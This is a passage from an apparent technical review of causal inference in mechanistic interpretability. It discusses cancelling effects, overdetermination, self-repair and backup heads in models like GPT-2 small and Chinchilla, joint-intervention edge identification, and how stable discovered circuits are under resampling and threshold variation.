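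Olko and colleagues estimated λ for each dataset as the cutoff on partial rank correlations that best separated the true graph's dependences from its independences. The estimate was around 0.2 for datasets that needed 20 observations and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000.

They also ran four published methods, including DiBS, on 90 datasets with 10 variables and 8,000 observations each. Average error was lower where the estimated λ was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.46. DiBS stopped improving after about 800 observations.

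The experiment doesn't show how many of the failures come from cancellation, because λ is also low when an edge is weak. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests for causal discovery in time series, covers the two separately. Some of its tests adjust the edge strengths until two routes cancel, and another shrinks all the effects towards zero. Olko and colleagues used only observational data and didn't give their methods the order of the variables. Someone analysing a network can intervene on it and knows the order of its components, so these failure rates are probably too pessimistic for that case. The networks that generated their data had random weights, so their experiment can't show how often effects cancel after training.

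### Opposing components in trained networks

The best-studied opposing components are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the right name in the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues found that these heads share all the properties of the name movers except the sign of what they write. If the two heads attended fully to a name, it would be among the five tokens whose logits they lower most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that the heads make the model's prediction less confident to avoid high loss when it is wrong.

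McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 does the same job on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output remained.

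This arrangement matches the three-variable example. A name mover (A) raises a name's logit (C) directly, but it also causes the negative head (B) to attend more to that name, which lowers the same logit. The two effects cancel only partly, since the model still ranks the right name first. This arrangement also leads to self-repair, because ablating the name mover removes what caused the suppression.

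Models other than GPT-2 small also have such heads. A test based on the weights of GPT-2 medium picked out two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the right answer on the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

*AtP* (2024) gives a more general measure, the ratio of a component's direct effect to its total effect. A ratio above 1 means that other routes offset part of the direct effect. The paper studies gradient-based estimates of patching effects, which can be close to zero for a component that matters when the direct and indirect parts of the gradient nearly cancel. It disrupts this cancellation by blocking the gradient at one later layer at a time. Of the three worst misses that this corrected, one component had no direct effect and the other two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. If the direct and total effects of those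 two had the same sign, other routes offset about 81% and 92% of the direct effect.

Those components were chosen because the original estimates had missed them, so they don't show how common strong cancellation is. Among all the components with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77, which suggests that other routes typically add to the direct effect. On the evidence so far, strong cancellation exists in trained networks and affects some important components, but it isn't typical.

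### Whether training favours cancellation

The usual defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. In the three-variable example, let a be the strength of A → B, b that of B → C and c that of A → C. The total effect of A on C is zero only if c = −ab. The values that satisfy this equation form a surface with no volume in the three-dimensional space of strengths, so any smooth prior over the strengths gives them probability zero.

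Soares and colleagues object that no finite dataset can distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation, and the strengths that produce near-cancellation occupy a nonzero volume of the space of possible strengths. If the three strengths are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the total effect lies within 0.03 of zero in about 3% of cases. If 3% of the roughly 11,300 ordered pairs of heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small nearly cancelled in this way, about 340 pairs would have a total effect too small to detect with 1,000 runs, even without any tendency towards cancellation.

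Mazaheri and colleagues object that the parameters of real systems are not drawn at random. They consider cancellation very likely in practice because both engineered and evolved systems contain pathways that compensate for disturbances. For example, one gene may stabilise the expression of another when a third is suppressed. Their examples are biological, but training also selects a neural network's weights to meet an objective, and components that counteract each other can help meet it.

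Training favours cancellation when it lowers the loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, and an early component copies one of them, adding 3 to its logit. If the copied token is correct 80% of the time, the loss is lowest at a logit difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Training would then favour a later component that subtracts 1.61, a little over half of what the first added. Subtracting the full 3 would be best only if the copied token were correct half the time, so that copying carried no information. By this reasoning, training should often produce partial cancellation, and nearly complete cancellation mainly where an early signal is useless for the final prediction.

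One such signal may exist in GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. Uncorrected, the route from input to output would tend to predict that each token repeats itself. McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads might form to suppress this, although that wouldn't explain the negative heads in models with separate matrices. Their other two hypotheses are that the heads reduce overconfidence or suppress naive copying. Measurements on GPT-2 small give some support to the overconfidence hypothesis, because head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence while most other heads increase it. The researchers stress that this could be a side effect, and they don't claim to know why the heads form.

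If training does favour opposition, a prior that treats edge strengths as independent gives too little probability to a strong positive effect paired with a matching negative one. This error matters little when each component has plenty of variation of its own, because the data then outweigh the prior, but it matters much more when one component closely follows another. Opposing effects and closely matched components may well occur together. McDougall and colleagues report that on the indirect object task the name movers entirely control the negative heads, so the negative heads may have little variation of their own. That is the situation in which the posterior gave a real edge a probability of 0.05. A report should therefore state, for each component, how much of its variance the other candidate parents leave unexplained. If that share is close to zero, a low edge probability is not evidence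 that the edge is absent.

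## When other components compensate for an intervention

An ablation that changes nothing doesn't show that an edge is absent, because another component may already be enough to produce the same result, or later components may make up for the loss. Interventions can therefore miss real edges, even though they are the natural remedy when one component follows another too closely for ordinary runs to reveal the edge.

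### Either of two components is enough

Suppose component C fires if A or B fires, and both fire on every prompt in the dataset. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still makes C fire, and ablating B changes nothing because of A. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If C adds 2 to the output score when it fires, the possible arrangements predict these drops in the score:

| What C needs | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
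|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Either one | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the experimenter starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "neither", 0.2 for "only A", 0.2 for "only B" and 0.1 for "either one", leaving out the last row for simplicity. Each single ablation gives a measured drop of 0 with a standard error of 0.4. These results practically rule out "only A" and "only B". But "neither" and "either one" predicted them equally well, so the odds remain 5 to 1 in favour of "neither". The probability that A is a parent of C falls from 0.3 to 0.17, and repeating the single ablations on more such prompts will not lower it further.

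Now the experimenter ablates both components, and the score drops by 2.0, again with a standard error of 0.4. "Either one" predicted 2 and "neither" predicted 0. If the measurement error is normal, the likelihood ratio is

exp(2.0² / (2 × 0.4²)) = exp(12.5) ≈ 270,000.

The odds are now about 54,000 to 1 in favour of "either one". The single ablations were needed as well as the joint one, because the predicted drop in the last column is 2 in every row of the table except the top one.

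The ratio is this large only because "neither" predicts a drop of exactly 0, but ablating any two components might do some general damage. If this damage alone would lower the score by 1, the ratio falls to exp(3.125), or about 23, and the final odds are less than 5 to 1. The experimenter can estimate this damage by ablating other pairs of similar components.

The edges are hidden here only because both components fire on every prompt. If A and B each fired independently on half the prompts, C would always fire when A did and only half the time when A didn't, so A's influence would be visible even without an intervention. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends varied datasets partly for this reason.

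### Adding signals as well as removing them

Switching A on in a prompt where neither A nor B fires reveals the edge that ablation missed, as in the earlier example with two copies of an input. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method by sorting a component's inputs into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own amount.

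Removing signals one at a time reveals all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, while inserting them one at a time reveals all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. An edge that appears only on removal therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only on insertion belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears both ways belongs to an ADDER. The cutoffs for removal and insertion have to be comparable, because if the insertion cutoff is too strict, weak ADDER edges will appear only in the removal results and look like parts of AND gates.

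Most circuit searches only remove signals. ACDC, which deletes edges one by one, would delete the edge from A because nothing changes, then keep the edge from B because A can no longer compensate for its removal. Testing the edges in the opposite order would keep the edge from A instead. Chen and colleagues found that such searches recover part of an OR gate, while gradient estimates recover none of it. The gradient misses both edges because C is already fully on, so a small change in either input has no effect.

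It is uncertain how often language models contain such gates. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect will often add up, which makes each of them detectable. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that the OR gates they found typically linked several backup paths for the same function.

### The discovery of self-repair

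In self-repair, a later component's contribution changes when an earlier one is missing. Philosophers call a similar case preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller says that simple ablation finds the component in Suzy's position, but finds the one in Billy's position only after the first is removed. That holds only if the compensation is incomplete, because when it is complete, ablating Suzy's component doesn't change the output either.

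In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small and found that other heads, which they called backup name movers, wrote the right name instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers from the same circuit changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

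In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens more widely. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the model's top answer. For the direct effect, they converted the layer's output straight into logits. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and let later layers recompute.

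For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

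Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensates for disabled components. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

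Self-repair can make a posterior strongly favor the wrong conclusion if the analyst treats a total effect as a direct one. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2 on the output, and later components restore 70% of the loss when it is ablated. The measured drop is then only 0.6. With a standard error of 0.4, comparing the likelihood of no edge (an effect of 0) with that of an edge (an effect of 2) gives odds of e⁵, about 150 to 1, against an edge that exists.

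Path patching and other forms of direct-effect patching avoid this error because they don't let other components respond. They don't help with overdetermination, though. In the example with A, B and C, patching only the edge from A to C leaves B on, so C still fires.

### Searching for backups

Gong and colleagues prove that some backup components cannot be detected in the intact model. They construct a case in which a backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect of zero. Any score based on these quantities must be the same for both, and only removing the main component distinguishes them.

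Their method, called CoAx, starts from a set S of components that the analyst already knows to matter. It ablates every other component u twice, once with S intact and once with S removed, and scores u by the difference:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact.

Subtracting the second term prevents components that were important all along from ranking highly. In the either-or example, ablating B lowers the score by 0 when A is intact and by 2 when A is ablated, so B would rank highly. With three name movers in S and 141 other heads to score, the method needs 284 evaluations per prompt. Testing every group of heads would be impossible.

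On the indirect object task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. These gave only 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads they removed and not just on how much they disturbed the model. The list of backup heads used as correct answers came from earlier work that also found them by removing the name movers, which probably makes the task easier. But performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the name movers and froze the highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, which supports the result.

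This approach requires a suspected component to start from. Without one, the analyst has to test pairs to find two components that are each sufficient. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and a graph with 32,000 edges has about 512 million pairs of edges.

Not every circuit has a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups to circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers removed a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour, then ran the same search on what was left. The new circuits recovered almost none of the behaviour. The researchers note that there could still be a backup that is spread over many edges or that a different search objective would find. Their search also relied on gradients, which can miss OR gates.

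### Is anything being repaired?

Ablation leaves the mechanisms of later components unchanged, so it adds no edges to the graph. The edge that carries the compensation existed before the ablation, and a complete graph should contain it. Terms such as "self-repair" and "backup" can mislead because they suggest that the network detects damage and reacts to it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to measure these existing connections. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

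They express each value as a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component to the right verdict was roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core signal. If γ is negative, the later component opposes the core neuron in normal operation, and ablation reduces that opposition. Of 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the indirect object task also followed the pattern, all with negative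 slopes.

The formula also allows for a backup that looks inactive. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes 0 in the normal model and 1 once the core signal is gone. It appears to switch on, but only because its two influences no longer cancel. This would reconcile the dormant backups of Gong and colleagues with a connection that is always present. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, the evidence covers only one kind of verdict and components chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The responses followed a straight line between −1 and 1, but there could still be a threshold outside that range, and they did level off beyond −1.

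On the dose scale, common ablations differ more than one would expect from their names. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so replacing the activation with the average of 3 gives the true statement a dose of 0 and removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, which reverses the signal and triples it. If the two activations were 4 and 3.5, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −15. A later component's response to such an ablation could be a poor guide to its response when the signal is merely absent. Ahmad and colleagues don't recommend a single replacement value, but an experimenter can compute and report the dose for each prompt.

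### Why causal effects need not chain

A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller shows this with a well-known philosophical example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking was necessary for survival, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The boulder has two opposing effects on survival, like the cancelling routes in the previous section. Even along a single route, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Suppose A raises B's activation from 3 to 5, and C fires whenever B's activation is above 2. Ablating B switches C off, but ablating A only lowers B's activation to 3, so C still fires.

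Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that A affects C whenever A affects B and B affects C. A must be able to set B to every value B can take, and every route from A to C must pass through B. The threshold example violates the first condition and the boulder example violates the second. Mueller thinks networks will rarely meet either condition, because many components influence any given B and many routes bypass it.

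A posterior can therefore assign a probability of 0.99 to a path from A to C without implying that ablating A has a 0.99 probability of changing C. If an analyst builds a circuit only from components that change the final output, it can also omit the causes of its own parts. An earlier study of the small model Pythia-70m produced a circuit for continuing numbered lists in which one layer-3 feature had no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers and then to increasing sequences. Keeping every such local cause would make the graph too large to read, so he suggests preferring those that matter across varied inputs.

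### Identifying edges through joint interventions

Mazaheri and colleagues give a procedure that finds edges even when effects along different routes cancel. It relies on a few definitions:

- B is a **most immediate child** of A if the edge A → B is the only directed path from A to B. Every component with children has at least one, because its earliest child in the causal order can't be reached through another child.
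- The **change set** of an intervention contains every component whose distribution changes. The experimenter can also compute a change set while holding other components fixed by intervention, which removes all routes through them.
- **Intervention-immediacy faithfulness** is the assumption that altering a component always changes its most immediate children, whatever else the experimenter holds fixed. With only one route between the two, there is nothing to cancel.

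Consider four components with the edges A → B, A → C and B → D, each of strength 1, and C → D of strength −1. The total effect of A on D is 1 − 1 = 0. In step 1, the experimenter alters each component alone:

| Component altered | Other components that change |
|---|---|
| A | B and C |
| B | D |
| C | D |
| D | none |

The procedure draws an edge for each change, then adds an edge wherever a path exists. Here it adds A → D because a path connects A to D through B. The result contains every real edge but may also contain false ones.

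In step 2, the procedure tests each edge by altering its source while holding the target's other candidate parents fixed. With B and C held fixed, altering A doesn't change D, so the procedure deletes A → D. With C held fixed, altering B does change D, so B → D stays. The other three edges also stay, and the result is the true graph, even though A and D never varied together. For n components, step 1 takes n interventions and step 2 takes at most one for each pair, so the total grows with n².

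The assumption is much weaker than strong faithfulness. In a linear model, requiring a detectable change of at least λ per unit means requiring every edge to have a strength of at least λ. If a graph has ten edges with strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 10% of models violate this assumption at λ = 0.01, compared with about 90% for strong faithfulness in simulations by Uhler and colleagues on graphs of similar size.

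Mazaheri and colleagues also simulated graphs of 10 variables and about 25 edges with strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. Methods that relied on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors, while the new procedure made about 6 when each intervention shifted its target by five standard deviations of the noise. They present the simulation as a test of cancellation, but independence tests have difficulty detecting edges that weak even when nothing cancels.

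### When only k components can change at once

In biology, altering many genes at once is difficult. Suppose the experimenter can alter at most two of the four components together. While altering A, the experimenter can hold B or C fixed, but not both. The change still reaches D through whichever one is not held fixed, so no permitted experiment justifies deleting A → D. The true graph and the graph with this extra edge belong to the same equivalence class.

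In general, if the experimenter can intervene on at most k components at once, the procedure can't rule out a direct edge between two components when blocking every other route between them requires holding at least k other components fixed. The output is the true graph plus all such edges, which Mazaheri and colleagues call its k-robust transitive closure. The four-node graph needs k = 3, because the experimenter must hold two components fixed while changing a third. An analyst who trusts a linear model can learn more from the same interventions, because the size of each change in D also helps distinguish between graphs. With B held fixed, raising A by 1 lowers D by 1 in the true graph, but by only 0.5 if there is also a direct edge of strength 0.5 from A to D.

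A transformer has far more parallel routes. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can reach the last MLP layer through any of 143 other heads and MLP layers. If all of them provided separate routes, the experimenter would have to hold those 143 components fixed and alter the first-layer head, so k would be 144. Software can do this in a single forward pass, which is essentially direct-effect patching.

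A network meets several of the procedure's conditions exactly. Its graph has no cycles, an experimenter can override any activation completely, and an intervention can change only later components. The procedure also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is doubtful when the graph includes only a few of the network's components.

Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the least secure condition, because it rules out problems from cancellation but not from redundancy. Suppose every intervention is an ablation. If either A or B is enough to activate C, the single ablations in step 1 don't change C, so step 2 never tests the two edges. If C needs both, step 1 finds both edges, but step 2 tests A → C with B ablated. C is already off, so ablating A has no effect and the procedure deletes a real edge.

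Knowing the layer order partly solves this problem. The analyst can skip step 1, treat every earlier component as a candidate parent, and test each edge twice, once with the other parents on and once with them off. Testing with the others off detects edges into an OR gate, and testing with them on detects edges into an AND gate. Both tests can still miss edges into mixed gates. For example, if C fires when A and B are both on or when E is on, A affects C only while B is on and E is off, and neither test uses that combination.

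### Choosing an intervention

The costs in this table are for one prompt and the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small.

| Intervention | What it can reveal | Patched runs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | The total effect of a component | 156 | Misses redundant components and understates those that others compensate for |
| Joint ablation | Components that replace one another | 12,090 for all pairs | General damage can look like redundancy, and larger groups remain untested |
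| Direct-effect patching | Individual edges, without compensation | About 11,300 for all edges | Misses OR gates and can create unnatural combinations of activations |

Single ablations are a reasonable first screen if the analyst treats a null result as evidence only against a component that acts alone. When the direct effect clearly exceeds the total effect, joint ablation can help identify what is offsetting it. The analyst can measure direct effects on the final logits without separate patched runs by converting each component's output into logits, as McGrath and colleagues did. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this conversion becomes less reliable in earlier layers.

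Subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along only one chosen direction, can produce the opposite error by showing an edge that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but it doesn't affect any later component. The second does affect the answer but is 0 on every normal prompt. The component therefore has no effect on which name the model normally chooses.

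An experimenter now patches along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two coordinates equally. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). To make the corrupted activation match the clean one along the diagonal, the patch adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer moves towards Mary. The patch has copied information from a coordinate that nothing reads into a normally dormant route.

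*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues (2023) as evidence that subspace patching can create such illusions, though Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the claim. Replacing the component's whole activation is an easy way to check for one. In this example, the replacement gives (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0, and the answer doesn't change. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, the experimenter shouldn't raise the probability of an edge until they have ruled out a dormant route.

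## Measuring how much a circuit changes when the analysis is repeated

Researchers who don't want to specify a likelihood and a prior can repeat their analysis with something changed and report each edge's inclusion frequency, which is the share of repeats in which the edge is selected. The meaning of this frequency depends on what they changed.

| Procedure | What changes between repeats | What stays the same | What an inclusion frequency of 90% means |
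|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | The mix of prompts, drawn from one dataset | The model, the dataset and all settings | About 90% of similar samples would give the edge |
| New or paraphrased prompts | The whole dataset | The model and all settings | 90% of the new datasets gave the edge |
| Threshold variation | The pruning thresholds | The model, the prompt and the edge scores | 90% of the configurations tried kept the edge |
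| Random deletion | The prompts that survive deletion | The model, the dataset and all settings | 90% of the thinned datasets gave the edge |

### Resampling the prompts

To bootstrap a circuit, a researcher draws N prompts at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N prompts. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher runs the whole discovery method, from scoring edges to pruning, on this new dataset, records the circuit, and repeats the process with a new draw.

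The mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits summarises how much they vary. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 contain 25 distinct edges in total, so their index is 15/25 = 0.6.

Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 resamples in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used EAP-IG, which refines edge attribution patching by averaging gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. They also repeated the analysis on newly generated datasets and, for two of the three tasks, on paraphrased prompts. Circuit error, in the last column, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

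| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
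| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The index averages 0.561 overall for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The paraphrase average leaves out verb agreement, so the three averages don't cover the same cases. On the five rows with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

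On the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the mean circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size from the same source, so there must be another explanation for the gap, probably that the datasets were not comparable.

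More stable circuits were not always more faithful to the full model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the verb agreement circuits were more stable than the later-year circuits, but they disagreed with the full model on 80% of prompts, compared with 21% for the later-year circuits.

Part of the instability comes from the spread of edge scores across prompts described earlier. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is about 0.5 for exact scores and often above 1 for plain edge attribution patching. With 100 prompts, the relative standard error of the mean score is about 5% for exact scores and often over 10% for the approximation, which would then need at least four times as many prompts for the same precision. The cutoff amplifies this noise because a small change in an edge's score can add the edge to the circuit or remove it.

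### A minimum standard for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit paper report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits with 20 edges each must share at least 18 edges to reach 0.8.

Only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes, with a perfect 1.00, and its circuit seems to consist of a single edge. Seven of the eight configurations that Méloux and colleagues tried on this task returned that same edge. The eighth, a variant of EAP-IG that averages gradients over activations instead of inputs, returned 21 other edges. The circuit errors were nearly the same, at about 0.06 for the single edge and 0.05 for the 21. The bootstrap did not reveal this disagreement because it held the configuration fixed.

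The index also depends on the size of the circuit. Two random selections of 90% of a model's edges have an expected index of about 0.82, so very large circuits can have a high index even when they overlap no more than expected by chance. Two random selections of 1% have an expected index of about 0.005. A report should therefore give the number of edges next to the index.

A circuit can fail the test and still have a reliable core. Suppose 20 edges score far above the threshold, and another 20 score so close to it that each passes in half the resamples, independently of the others. Two circuits will share about 25 of the 35 edges that appear in at least one of them, for an index of 0.71, even though 20 edges appear every time. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by importance might reveal such a core. Reporting how often each edge is included would also reveal it.

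The cause of a low index can't be determined from the index alone. In GPT-2 small, the distribution of the index sometimes had several peaks, which could happen if the method were switching between distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues say that a few borderline edges could have the same effect. They also say that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since better scores or more data might remove the instability.

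### Varying the settings

Changing the analyst's settings can alter a circuit more than changing the sample does. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which activations they used as replacements. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086.

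In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the settings and the sample together on the same task and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. Four appeared in more than 80%, and the most frequent, from MLP layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. This last figure reflects both sampling noise and disagreement between settings, so it would change if they had chosen different settings.

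*CIRCUS* varies only the pruning. It starts with an attribution graph for a single prompt, whose nodes are learned features and whose weighted edges estimate direct effects. One threshold determines which nodes to keep, and another which edges. The method prunes the same graph with several combinations of the two thresholds, and an edge's score s is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it. Edges with s = 1 form the core. Those with s of at least 0.5 but less than 1 are contingent, meaning they may be alternative pathways worth reporting, and those below 0.5 count as noise.

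The score adds no information beyond an edge's weight if the configurations differ only in their edge threshold. With thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, for example, an edge is in the core exactly when its weight exceeds 0.03. *CIRCUS* avoids this by pairing a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and a loose node threshold with a strict edge threshold, so that no configuration contains another.

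With nine such configurations, the core retained an average of 81% of the total edge weight over 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 89% over 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. It retained more than an equal number of the most influential edges on 47 Gemma prompts and 19 Llama prompts. Edges picked at random from those that any configuration kept were a surprisingly strong baseline on Gemma, where the core beat them on only 37 prompts, but the core beat them on all 20 Llama prompts.

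In a separate analysis with three configurations, the core had 625 edges, or 2.5% of all the edges kept at least once. About 6,200 contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence, so publishing only the core would leave out much of that influence. The core also tends to shrink as the analyst tries more configurations, because an edge is excluded if it is missing from any of them. With 25 configurations, the estimated size was between 180 and 265 edges.

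*CIRCUS* also tests the core causally on 20 prompts by patching its nodes with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. This moved the logits towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, 1.6 for nodes matched on influence, and 34.2 for all the nodes that any configuration kept. This is good evidence that the core as a whole matters, but it doesn't test individual edges. The rank correlation between stability and the effect of ablation was only 0.29, so an edge with a higher stability score often had a smaller effect.

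Although *CIRCUS* compares its score to a posterior inclusion probability, it warns that the score is not a posterior over all ways of pruning.

Some uncertainty scores don't count repeats, so they can't be compared directly with inclusion frequencies. For example, *CIRCUS* cites a 2025 paper by Anatoly Krasnovsky, *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, which studies circuit uncertainty through coherence scores.

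### Guaranteeing stability by deleting prompts

*Certified Circuits* aims to prove that a circuit is stable rather than estimate how stable it is. The method deletes each prompt independently with probability p, runs any circuit discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component or edge if the runs give statistical confidence that more than a share τ of such runs would select it. It excludes one if more than τ of the runs would leave it out, and it abstains in all other cases. The final circuit omits any component or edge on which the method abstains.

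Deletion makes a guarantee possible because a run can't depend on a prompt it never sees. Suppose someone replaces r of the prompts. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all r of them and comes out exactly as before. The replacements can therefore change an edge's inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ will stay above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

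r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the guarantee covers any nine replacements. It also covers adding or removing up to nine prompts.

The paper describes the result as an unchanged decision, but its proof only guarantees that the inclusion probability stays on the same side of one half. Nine replacements could lower an inclusion probability from 0.91 to about 0.54. The edge would still have a majority, but a new run of the method would abstain on it.

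Covering more changes requires deleting more prompts. For GPT-2 small, the experiments started with 100 prompts and deleted each with probability 0.95 or 0.99, leaving an average of five prompts or one per run. At 0.99, about 37% of runs would have no prompts left, so the result also depends on how the algorithm handles an empty dataset.

Heavy deletion also changes what the circuit describes. The earlier model uses route 1 on 60% of prompts and route 2 on the other 40%, so if each run keeps a single prompt, the routes appear in 60% and 40% of runs. Both shares are between 0.1 and 0.9, so the method abstains on both routes and the certified circuit contains neither. The bootstrap with a threshold of 0.5 on the mean effect had selected route 1 nearly every time. With so few prompts per run, certification favours edges that matter on almost every prompt over those that matter on average.

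On three language tasks, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On the hardest version of the indirect object task, which adds distracting clauses to the prompts, they raised accuracy from 85% to 91%. The strict cutoff itself seems to help. In an image classifier, keeping every neuron that more than half the runs selected gave less accurate circuits on all five benchmarks with the same number of runs.

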